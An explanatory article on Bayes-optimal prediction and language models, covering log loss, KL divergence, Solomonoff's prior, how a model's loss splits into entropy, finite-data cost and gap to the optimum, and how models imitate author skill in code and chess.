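# Bayes-optimal prediction in language models and how far real models fall short of it

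## How a language model's predictions are scored

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the pieces that did come next get higher probabilities. A model with only this training is called a base model. Chat assistants start as base models and then receive further training.

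Probability theory limits how well any language model can predict text. Given the ways the text could have arisen, and how likely each was beforehand, exactly one forecast has the lowest expected error. Statisticians call this forecast Bayes-optimal. Real models come very close to it on some tasks and stay far from it on others. The unit for measuring this gap comes from the way developers score predictions.

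### Tokens and log loss

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, including any leading space. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words*, "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). A separate program called a tokenizer splits the text, and different models use different tokenizers.

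The network computes a score, which can be any real number, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show this with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

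Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. If it is "that", the loss is 3.64 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The loss on each prediction depends only on the probability of the actual next token.

The logarithm is practical because it lets losses be added. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the tokens' log losses add up to minus the logarithm of the text's probability. A good code can store a token in about as many bits as its log loss, which is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. If a model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs, its loss is infinite.

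### Entropy, KL divergence and log-perplexity

Even a perfect predictor can have some loss, because the process that generates the text (the source) may be random. The entropy of the source is the average log loss of a predictor that uses the source's exact probabilities. For a fair coin, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit per flip. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits.

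A predictor that uses the wrong probabilities loses more than the entropy, and the expected extra is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). With p for the correct distribution and q for the one used to predict,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over everything that could come next. Take a fair coin and a model that gives heads 0.9. Its expected loss is ½ × 0.152 + ½ × 3.322 = 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.74 is KL divergence. The order matters. A model that gives heads 0.5 when the true chance is 0.9 loses only 0.53 bits more than it has to.

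Nobody can compute the entropy of English or of computer code this way, because nobody knows the probability distribution that generates the text. Developers can instead compute log-perplexity, the average log loss per token on a fixed set of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". It takes the probability the model gives "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for each of the other tokens, and averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the three tokens after "I" got probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the log-perplexity is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the value in nats, here 4, which is also the score of a model that always spreads its probability evenly over four tokens.

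A model's average loss per token depends on its tokenizer as well as its predictions. Suppose two models give a paragraph the same probability, for a total loss of 120 bits. If the first model's tokenizer splits the paragraph into 30 tokens and the second's into 40, their log-perplexities are 4 and 3 bits per token, so the second model looks better even though both predicted the paragraph equally well. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend perplexity mainly for comparing models that share a tokenizer.

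In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* lists different tokenizers for GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o. A blog commentary, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer.

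### A coin of unknown bias

The calculations above took the correct probabilities as known. A predictor usually has to work them out from what it has seen so far, and a coin is the simplest case. Call its chance of heads θ. Before any flips, a predictor needs some distribution over the possible values of θ, the prior. Take the uniform one, which treats every value from 0 to 1 alike. After some flips, Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, the posterior:

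posterior weight of θ ∝ prior weight of θ × probability of the observed flips if θ is the bias.

After 7 heads in 10 flips the posterior weight is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³. A bias of 0.7 now has 2.3 times the weight of 0.5 and 4.6 times the weight of 0.9, but neither of those is out of the running. The forecast for the next flip is the average of θ under these weights:

∫ θ⁸(1−θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1−θ)³ dθ = 8/12.

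In general, after s heads in n flips, the forecast probability of heads is (s+1)/(n+2), a rule that Laplace found in the eighteenth century. The rule is equivalent to adding one head and one tail to the record and taking the frequency of heads. The raw frequency here is 7/10, and its expected loss is only 0.004 bits higher, but it fails badly on short records. After a single flip that lands heads, Laplace's rule gives 2/3, while the raw frequency is 1, so the loss is infinite if the next flip is a tail.

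If a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 after the same 7 heads in 10 flips, its expected loss on the next flip is ⅔ × 0.152 + ⅓ × 3.322 = 1.21 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for the forecast of 8/12. The model's expected loss is about 0.29 bits higher per flip for as long as 8/12 is the right forecast.

These figures depend on the prior, even when the flips and the rule stay the same. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses two coin priors in its experiments with small models, one uniform and one where θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Under the second prior, 7 heads in 10 flips favour 0.8 over 0.2 by 4⁷/4³ = 256 to 1, and the best forecast of heads is 0.798.

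### Why the posterior average is the best forecast

The coin is an instance of a general result with a short proof. Suppose chance picks a source θ from the prior, and the source then produces a context c (the text so far) and a next token x. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of x given c is

p(x|c) = Σ over θ of P(θ|c) × P(x|θ, c).

This is each source's forecast, weighted by that source's posterior probability; for a continuous range of sources an integral replaces the sum. Let q be any other forecast that uses only c. Its expected log loss is

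Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q) = entropy of p + KL(p‖q).

The first term doesn't involve q, so the choice of forecast affects only the second. That term is never negative. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

with equality only if q = p throughout. So the posterior average has the lowest expected loss of all forecasts from the same context, and the excess loss of any other forecast equals its KL divergence from that average. The predictor that always gives this forecast is the Bayes-optimal predictor.

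The same holds for a long text because the losses on its tokens add. The expected KL divergences for each token sum to the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that the source and the predictor assign to the whole text. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) uses this identity to define cumulative loss. We can therefore average the sources' probabilities once, for entire sequences, and compute each next-token forecast as a ratio of those averages.

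The proof holds only if the data come from the assumed family of sources, with the assumed prior. A wrong prior is often a mild problem. If the coins really are 0.2 or 0.8 and a predictor starts from the uniform prior, then after 7 heads in 10 its forecast of 0.667 adds 0.06 bits to its expected loss on the next flip, and more flips shrink the difference. A wrong family can be much worse. If a machine strictly alternates heads and tails, a predictor that assumes independent flips of a biased coin will stay near ½ forever and lose about 1 bit per flip, while someone who knew the machine could predict every flip with no loss. Nobody has written down the family or the prior for language, as an experimenter can for coins, so what counts as optimal prediction of language depends on which ones are assumed.

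The theorem also doesn't show how to compute the forecast. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove the same result for prompts that contain worked examples. They caution that the result defines the best function without showing that any given network design can represent or learn it. The posterior average may include more sources than any computer could go through, and training on finite data may produce a different function. Reducing the training loss moves a model toward the posterior average, but how close it gets is an empirical question.

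### The gap to the optimum and regret

A model's loss can be compared with that of two predictors. The first is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which sees the same context as the model and has to infer the source. The model's *gap to the optimum* is its expected log loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The second predictor knows the source, and any predictor's *regret* is its expected log loss minus that of this one. The literature uses the word "informed" inconsistently. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses it for the predictor that knows the true source, while Feder and Urbanke's "informed Bayes" predictor knows only the family and the prior.

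On the coin, after 7 heads in 10 flips and with the uniform prior, the expected losses on the next flip are:

| Predictor | Forecast of heads | Expected loss (bits) | Regret (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bias | θ itself | 0.86 | 0 | not applicable |
| Bayes-optimal | 8/12 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0 |
| The model above | 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The 0.86 figure is the coin's entropy averaged over the posterior, since the bias is still uncertain, with values around 0.7 remaining plausible. The optimal predictor has 0.06 bits of regret because it doesn't know the bias, and no other predictor could remove that regret using the same ten flips. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) expresses this unavoidable part as an expected KL divergence between the true source's forecast and the posterior average. The model's regret of 0.35 bits is the unavoidable 0.06 plus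 the 0.29 gap between the model and the optimal predictor.

More data reduces the optimal predictor's regret but doesn't necessarily reduce a model's gap from that predictor. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the optimal predictor's regret has fallen to 0.007 bits. A model that still assigns heads a probability of 0.9 has a gap of 0.23 bits, which accounts for nearly all of its regret.

When there are only a few possible sources, the optimal predictor's total regret stays small however long the sequence runs. With the prior that allows only 0.2 and 0.8, the average probability of a sequence is always at least half its probability under the true coin. Halving the probability adds one bit, so total regret can't exceed 1 bit over any number of flips. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives the general limit, which is minus the logarithm of the true source's prior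 weight.

The gap can be negative for a particular source, but not on average over the prior. Suppose the coin that gave 7 heads in 10 has a bias of 0.9. The model's expected loss on the next flip is then 0.47 bits and the Bayes-optimal predictor's is 0.68, a gap of about −0.22. Feder and Urbanke allow for this in tests where they fix some of the source's parameters instead of drawing them all from the prior. A model that beats the optimum on a hand-picked source has a bias that happens to match the source's, and it does worse than the optimum on average over all the coins that could have produced the same ten flips.

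## What "Bayes-optimal given the training data" means

The coin calculations started from a prior someone chose, but a language model has only its training corpus to learn from. How far its predictions fall short of the best possible ones therefore depends on what we allow the best predictor to know beyond the text it is given.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers compare models with three different ideal predictors. All three see the current document up to the token they have to predict.

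| Predictor | What else it knows | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source predictor | The exact process behind this document | Nothing |
| Family predictor | The family of possible sources and how common each one is | Which source produced this document |
| Corpus predictor | A training corpus and a general prior | The family, how common each source is, and which one produced this document |

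A predictor further down the table has less information, so on average it can't beat the ones above it. The source and family predictors are the two from the coin examples. For natural text, only the corpus predictor is a fair comparison for a language model, because the model also has to learn from examples what kinds of sources exist.

Measuring a model against the source predictor can make it look worse than it is. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) tests a model on synthetic records of orders on a financial exchange. For one type of data, the exact Bayes forecast was available, and the model's loss matched that of the forecast across the full range of context lengths. For the other types, the model was compared with an oracle that knew the hidden state of the market, and the gaps were about ten times as large. The paper attributes these gaps to the unavoidable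 extra loss from having to infer that state. A comparison with an oracle alone can't separate this extra loss from the model's own errors.

The predictor with the lowest loss on the training corpus differs from the one that is Bayes-optimal given the corpus. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train for one epoch* (2024), where an epoch is one pass through the training data, shows that when each context occurs only once in the data, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives probability 1 to whatever token followed. It has zero loss on the corpus, but infinite loss on new text if a different token follows one of those contexts. The predictor that is Bayes-optimal given the corpus avoids this because it averages over many explanations of the corpus, most of which give other tokens some probability.

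### Two levels of inference

Write D for the corpus and c for the current document so far. Let a hypothesis h be an account of how text arises that is complete enough to give every possible next token a probability. The corpus predictor's forecast is

p(x|c, D) = Σ over h of P(h|c, D) × p(x|h, c).

This is the posterior average from the coin, with the corpus added to the evidence.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, divide the unknowns into two parts. One part, ψ, covers what a predictor can learn across documents, such as grammar, common knowledge, and which kinds of documents exist. The other, θ, is specific to one document and covers things like its author, topic and task. The forecast then becomes a double average:

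p(x|c, D) = Σ over ψ of P(ψ|c, D) × [Σ over θ of P(θ|ψ, c) × p(x|θ, c)].

Suppose a document begins "Preheat the oven to 180°C". The predictor has already learned from the corpus what recipes look like, and that writers who use Celsius usually weigh flour in grams. The opening words show that this document is a recipe by such a writer. In a language model, training carries out the inference from the corpus, at least approximately, and stores the result in the weights. The model then uses in-context learning to infer what kind of document it is reading.

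Jeon and colleagues prove that the optimal predictor's average loss splits exactly along these lines. For M documents of T tokens each,

optimal loss per token = entropy + I(corpus; ψ)/(MT) + I(document; θ|ψ)/T.

The entropy here is the loss of a predictor that is given each document's θ. I is mutual information, which measures how much information the text provides about the unknown, and therefore the total extra loss incurred by a predictor that has to learn it. The extra loss from learning ψ is spread over the whole corpus, while learning θ adds loss in every document.

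These two losses can differ greatly in size. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of 256 coin flips each, with a new coin for every record. All the coins come from one mint, which makes either coins of every bias equally often or only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Not knowing which kind of mint it is adds at most 1 bit to the total loss, or 0.000004 bits per flip. If the mint makes only 0.2 and 0.8 coins, not knowing which coin is in use adds about 1 bit in every record, or 0.004 bits per flip. Earlier records can't reveal the next coin's bias, however many there are, but they do provide a better prior. Feder and Urbanke found that on 256 flips of such coins, a Bayesian predictor with the two-point prior loses 2.29 bits less than one with the uniform prior.

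The added loss per document can still be small. If each document comes from one of N types, Jeon and colleagues show that having to identify the type adds at most ln N nats to the document's total loss. For a million types, that is 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token in a 1,000-token document.

An optimal predictor also gives some weight to unlikely readings of a document. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example with two hypotheses. One has a posterior probability of 95% and gives a token zero probability, while the other has a posterior probability of 5% and gives that token a probability of 0.8. The optimal predictor averages the two, weighted by their posteriors, and gives the token a probability of 0.04. A predictor that kept only the leading hypothesis would have infinite loss if the token occurred.

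How well a model identifies the task in a document also depends on the mix of tasks in its training data. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) find that training distributions with more weight on extreme tasks help a model recognise the task when the test tasks differ from the training ones, but make it generalise worse when training data are limited.

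### Solomonoff's prior over programs

The corpus predictor needs a prior that covers every kind of source that might have produced human text. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff made the most general proposal, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight.

Take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the input starts with a particular program p of ℓ(p) bits is 2^(−ℓ(p)). Solomonoff's prior probability for a text x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

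M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add unneeded bits to a shorter one. The forecast for the next symbol is a ratio of two such sums, M(xa)/M(x) for symbol a. These forecasts can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more.

The main result is a limit on total loss. Suppose the text comes from a source μ, and the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities is K(μ) bits long. The random input starts with that program with probability 2^(−K(μ)), so

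M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

loss of Solomonoff's predictor on x ≤ loss of the source predictor on x + K(μ) bits.

This is the earlier limit for averages over sources (the negative logarithm of the true source's prior weight), applied to all programs. It holds for text of any length. Suppose the shortest program for the source of a corpus takes up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. Over 10 trillion tokens, the excess then averages at most 0.0008 bits per token. A program for human text might have to be large, since every name, date and telephone number that the source can reproduce adds to its length.

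The result assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities, which may not be true of human writing. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version without this assumption. On any sequence, the total loss of a weighted average of predictors is at most a constant higher than that of any single predictor in it, and the constant is again minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight.

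Solomonoff wrote about single sequences, but a training corpus is a set of separate documents. Joining the documents into one string adds information that may not belong there, such as their order. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, instead puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on each document. The total excess loss on the corpus is at most the negative logarithm of the weight this prior gives to the machine that generated the documents. The average excess per document falls towards zero as the corpus grows, so Young proposes this predictor as the upper limit of what a trained language model could achieve.

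No computer can run either predictor. Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can distinguish a program that will print x later from one that will run forever without printing it. Running more programs for longer only raises a lower bound on M(x).

Sterkenburg gives another proof that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of bits by always adding the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. Yet a short program, consisting of the predictor's code and a few extra lines, generates the sequence, so the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on it can't exceed that program's length. If a computer could run Solomonoff's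 predictor, its total loss on the sequence built from it would be both limited and unlimited, which is a contradiction.

Even a useful estimate of Solomonoff's loss is hard to get. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) uses data from randomly sampled programs, so each sequence has a known program that generates it. The length of that program gives an upper bound on the loss, but the bound is loose if the program contains useless code. The researchers removed instructions that cancelled each other or came after the last output, which often shortened programs by a third, but they still described getting a meaningful bound as "far from easy".

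### The optimum depends on the prior

The Bayes-optimal forecast depends on the prior, so even with unlimited computing power, a model's gap to the optimum has no definite size until someone chooses a prior.

In the coin example, the gap changes with the prior even when the model and the flips stay the same. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after 7 heads in 10 flips has a gap of 0.29 bits under the uniform prior, 0.07 bits under the prior that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and zero under a prior that puts all its weight on a bias of 0.9.

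Likewise, any language model is optimal under a prior that is certain that text follows that model's own probabilities. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such arbitrary choices, but it depends on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever with a six-line one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. After ten zeros, a prior based on Python therefore favours another zero. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single basic instruction and endless zeros take more code, and a prior based on that language would favour a one.

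*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats language models as practical approximations to Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg points out that any prediction method a computer can run counts as such an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on running time. Calling a language model an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor therefore doesn't show that it predicts well.

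### How much the replies rescue

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach answer that the choice of programming language makes only a limited difference. A program written in one language will run in another if a translator is added in front of it, so switching languages changes the total loss by at most about the translator's length. If the translator is one megabyte, or 8 million bits, the two languages' average losses over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens differ by at most 0.0000008 bits per token.

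This largely answers the objection for ordinary programming languages and losses averaged over a huge corpus, but it helps much less with a test on new text. If two total losses never differ by more than 8 million bits, the losses on a stretch of text after the corpus can still differ by up to 16 million bits. On a test set of a million tokens, that is 16 bits per token, far more than any gap we would want to measure. The real difference may be tiny, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Two priors could agree on nearly all common topics and still disagree about a rare one.

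The translator can also be arbitrarily long if we may choose the language after seeing the text. For example, we could choose a language in which one short instruction prints the entire corpus, and a predictor based on that language would have almost no loss on the corpus. We could allow only languages with a short translator to some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that we would still have to choose the standard machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions only those results that hold for every universal machine, so a gap of 0.25 nats on a particular test set would not count.

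The protection covers only prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an ideal agent choosing actions with such a prior can misbehave drastically if its universal machine is a poor one.

Another reply is that forecasts from different priors converge with enough data. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the uniform coin prior gives a forecast of 0.667, while a prior equivalent to having already seen ten heads and ten tails gives 0.567. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the forecasts are 0.700 and 0.696. Neth explains why the same holds for Solomonoff's priors. Each gives every text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it, and a standard theorem then implies that their forecasts almost surely converge.

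*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses this to argue that the choice of universal machine matters only for short sequences, and that any sequence can be made long by putting existing knowledge in front of it. A training corpus is one such prefix. Young shows that updating a Solomonoff predictor on a corpus produces another Solomonoff predictor with a different universal machine. Learning from the corpus therefore amounts to adopting a programming language that suits it.

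This reply is stronger for common patterns than for rare ones. A corpus may contain millions of examples of English word order but only two documents about a minor court case, so the prior still matters for the court case. Convergence can also fail if one prior rules out what another allows. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the prior that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 gives a forecast of 0.8, and more flips at the same rate won't bring it to 0.7. The guarantee of convergence applies to predictors that use Solomonoff's prior, which can't be computed. Neth shows that computable approximations may lack this guarantee, because each one gives zero probability to some sequence that a program could generate, and two of them may rule out different sequences. More shared evidence can then even drive them towards complete disagreement.

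The remaining reply is to measure the gap only on tasks where everyone agrees on the prior. In experiments like Feder and Urbanke's, the researchers choose the distribution they draw each source from, so the optimum is a definite number. This fully answers the objection for those tasks, but a small gap on artificial sources doesn't imply a small one on natural text.

Some natural text comes close to this standard. After a corpus full of correct arithmetic, any prior that gives the rules of arithmetic reasonable weight will lead to a nearly certain prediction of the next digit in a multiplication. Almost all of a model's loss on that digit is therefore its gap from the Bayes-optimal prediction, though finding the digit may take more computation than the model has. Predictions of the next sentence of a novel depend more on the prior, so a claim about the gap on such text needs to state its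 prior, or at least show that the result holds for a wide range of priors.

### Splitting a model's loss into three parts

Once someone has specified the source and the prior, a model's expected loss on new text splits into three parts:

model's loss = entropy of the source + cost of finite data + gap to the optimum.

The cost of finite data is the corpus predictor's loss minus the source predictor's. Here is an invented example, in nats per token:

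3.00 = 2.40 + 0.35 + 0.25.

The source predictor would have a loss of 2.40, the corpus predictor 2.75 and the model 3.00, or perplexities of about 11, 16 and 20. The model's regret is 0.60, but a better way of learning from the same data could remove at most 0.25 of it.

The 0.35 includes both levels of inference. Suppose 0.05 of it comes from what the corpus leaves uncertain about text in general, and 0.30 from having to identify the current document. A larger corpus could reduce the total by at most 0.05. The other 0.30 would shrink only with longer contexts, because the loss from identifying each document would be averaged over more tokens.

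The choice of prior affects only how the model's loss above the source's is divided between the loss due to finite data and the model's gap from optimal. If another prior gives an optimal loss of 2.65, the same model has a loss due to finite data of 0.25 and a gap of 0.35. The definition of the source affects how the optimal loss is divided between the source's own loss and the loss due to finite data. A source predictor that also knew how the author planned to end the story might have a loss of 2.20, which would raise the loss due to finite data to 0.55. The gap would stay at 0.25, because the corpus predictor makes the same predictions however the source is defined.

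Developers can directly measure only one of the four numbers, the 3.00. The entropy of natural text is uncertain, and nobody can run the ideal corpus predictor. But a better model can put a lower limit on the gap. Suppose a second model learns from the same corpus and reaches 2.90 on the same kind of text. The first model's gap is then at least 0.10 under any prior whose optimal predictor does at least as well as the second model. Solomonoff's predictor does, on average over a long enough text, apart from a small allowance for the length of the second model's program, including its training code.

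## What an optimal predictor would write

An optimal predictor forecasts what the author of a text will write next, whether or not it is true. After "The best remedy for a fever is" in a medical textbook from 1800, it gives "bleeding" a high probability, even if the rest of its training corpus leaves no doubt that bloodletting harms patients. That forecast has the lowest expected log loss because it matches what the author believed.

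### Novices and experts

Suppose that 70% of the people who answer questions on a website are novices, who are right 40% of the time, and 30% are experts, who are right 95% of the time. Each author's answers are independent of one another. For an author who hasn't answered anything yet, the optimal forecast of a correct answer is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 56.5%.

Suppose the author has given two wrong answers. A novice does this with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and an expert with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.252 for novices and 0.00075 for experts, or odds of 336 to 1 that the author is a novice. The chance that the next answer is correct drops to 40.2%, close to the novices' rate of 40%.

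| Answers so far | Chance that the author is an expert | Chance that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 56.5% |
| One wrong | 3.4% | 41.9% |
| Two wrong | 0.3% | 40.2% |
| One right | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Two right | 70.7% | 78.9% |

The predictor may have the correct answers to every question, and it needs them to forecast the experts well. But if it gave the correct answer a probability of 99% after two mistakes, its expected loss on whether the next answer is right would be 3.98 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for the forecast of 40.2%. So a wrong answer from an optimal predictor doesn't show that it lacks the correct one.

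Information about the author changes the forecast. If the website reliably marks someone as an expert, the chance of a correct answer is 95%, at least until mistakes appear. An author's claim to be an expert is weaker evidence. If 80% of experts and 20% of novices make that claim, an author who makes it has a 74.7% chance of answering correctly.

### Bugs in code

Real models also write worse after bad examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, a family of early OpenAI models trained on public code from GitHub. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many, Codex wrote worse code than it did after good examples. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size, as expected if larger models are better at matching the quality of the code in the prompt. According to the paper, the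 models probably weren't just confused by strange input, since bugs like these are common on GitHub.

Models can do worse after buggy code even without imitating a worse programmer, because the rest of the program may have to work around the bug. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish programs that began with a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of first attempts that passed the tests fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. In 90% of instances, the bug did not change the models' usual completions. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from failing to react to the bug, so it is weak evidence about whether the models were imitating a worse programmer.

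In a cleaner test, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025, *LLMs are Bug Replicators*) gave seven models the code leading up to a line that a programmer had got wrong and later fixed. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. The programmer's original mistake accounted for 44% of the bugs, and for 83% of GPT-4o's.

The models might have memorised those mistakes, since old versions of code stay online. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked for this with 16,899 pairs of one-line bugs and their fixes. For 67% of the pairs, they found neither version in the main body of code used to train the models. The models still wrote the buggy line much more often than the fix, although the imbalance was greatest when only the bug had been in the training data. Memorisation adds to the effect but doesn't seem to account for all of it. Both studies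 tested only lines where a programmer had made a mistake, so the results overstate how often models write bugs in ordinary code.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also found that, for bug-fix pairs absent from the training data, the models' average log loss per token was lower on the fix in 56–58% of cases. The models could still write the bug more often, because fixes tend to be longer, and a longer line can be less likely as a whole even if its tokens are on average a little easier to predict.

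Results for newer coding tools are mixed. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot and Cursor produced more defects when the surrounding file contained commented-out faulty code. The tools adapted the faulty code to its surroundings rather than simply copying it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that read a whole project before adding to it. In *SoK* (2025), however, models shown a single piece of vulnerable code didn't reproduce the vulnerability. One example may have been too little evidence for these models, or their later training may have made them less imitative.

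### Chess at the level of the game

Chess makes it easier to study information that a model has but doesn't show in its output, because researchers can measure playing strength directly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in 16 million records of human games, which didn't include the players' ratings. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity then distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached only 69.3% on an untrained network.

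The model won 69.6% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, counting draws as half a win. When each game started with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Random moves are evidence of very weak players, and the classifier labeled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen then took the average difference between the model's internal activity in strong and weak players' games and added it to that activity while the model played. This raised the score after random openings to 43.2%.

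The adjustment taught the model no new chess, so at least half of the drop came from the model not using ability it already had. The rest may have come from positions that were unfamiliar or harder to play.

Developers can also tell the model how strong the players are. Allie, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), receives both players' ratings at the start of each game record. Each rating is represented as a blend of a "weak" token for 500 and a "strong" token for 3000, so a rating of 1500 is 60% weak and 40% strong. Allie's predicted moves therefore depend on the stated ratings as well as on the play so far.

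### Sampling and the most likely answer

A separate rule turns a model's probabilities into text. The simplest rule picks each token at random with the probability the model gave it. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. They divide the model's scores by the temperature before applying softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1.

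Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the model assigns 40% probability to the correct one and 20% to each wrong one. Sampling from the same model produces the correct answer 57% of the time at temperature 0.5, 84% of the time at 0.25, and almost every time near 0.

Always picking the most likely answer can make a model more accurate than every author it learned from. In the example with novices and experts, a model that reproduces the mixture at temperature 1 is right 56.5% of the time, while the experts are right 95% of the time. But if the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the correct answer is always the most likely one, even after two mistakes, so a model that always picks the most likely answer is right 100% of the time.

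If everyone who gets a question wrong makes the same mistake, the correct answer still leads at first, by 56.5% to 43.5%. But after two wrong answers, the shared mistake leads by 59.8% to 40.2%, and a model that always picks the most likely answer is then wrong every time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that low temperature is necessary for a model to outscore the best author in a simple setting where every author is equally likely to have written on any given question. A model that copies the mixture of authors exactly has an expected score equal to the average of the authors' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best author's.

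They tested the idea on chess, using models with 50 million parameters (adjustable weights) trained on the text of games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The training games came only from players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

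At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. They exceeded their training players' maximum rating only at low temperatures. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning rose by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it rose by over 5. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at a key moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

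The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. They also found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group. Choosing the most likely move removes errors that players don't share, but it can't produce an idea that none of them has. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it produces new kinds of reasoning.

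In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same effect with invented facts. They simulated authors who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. A model trained on 100 such authors answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the authors' 20%.

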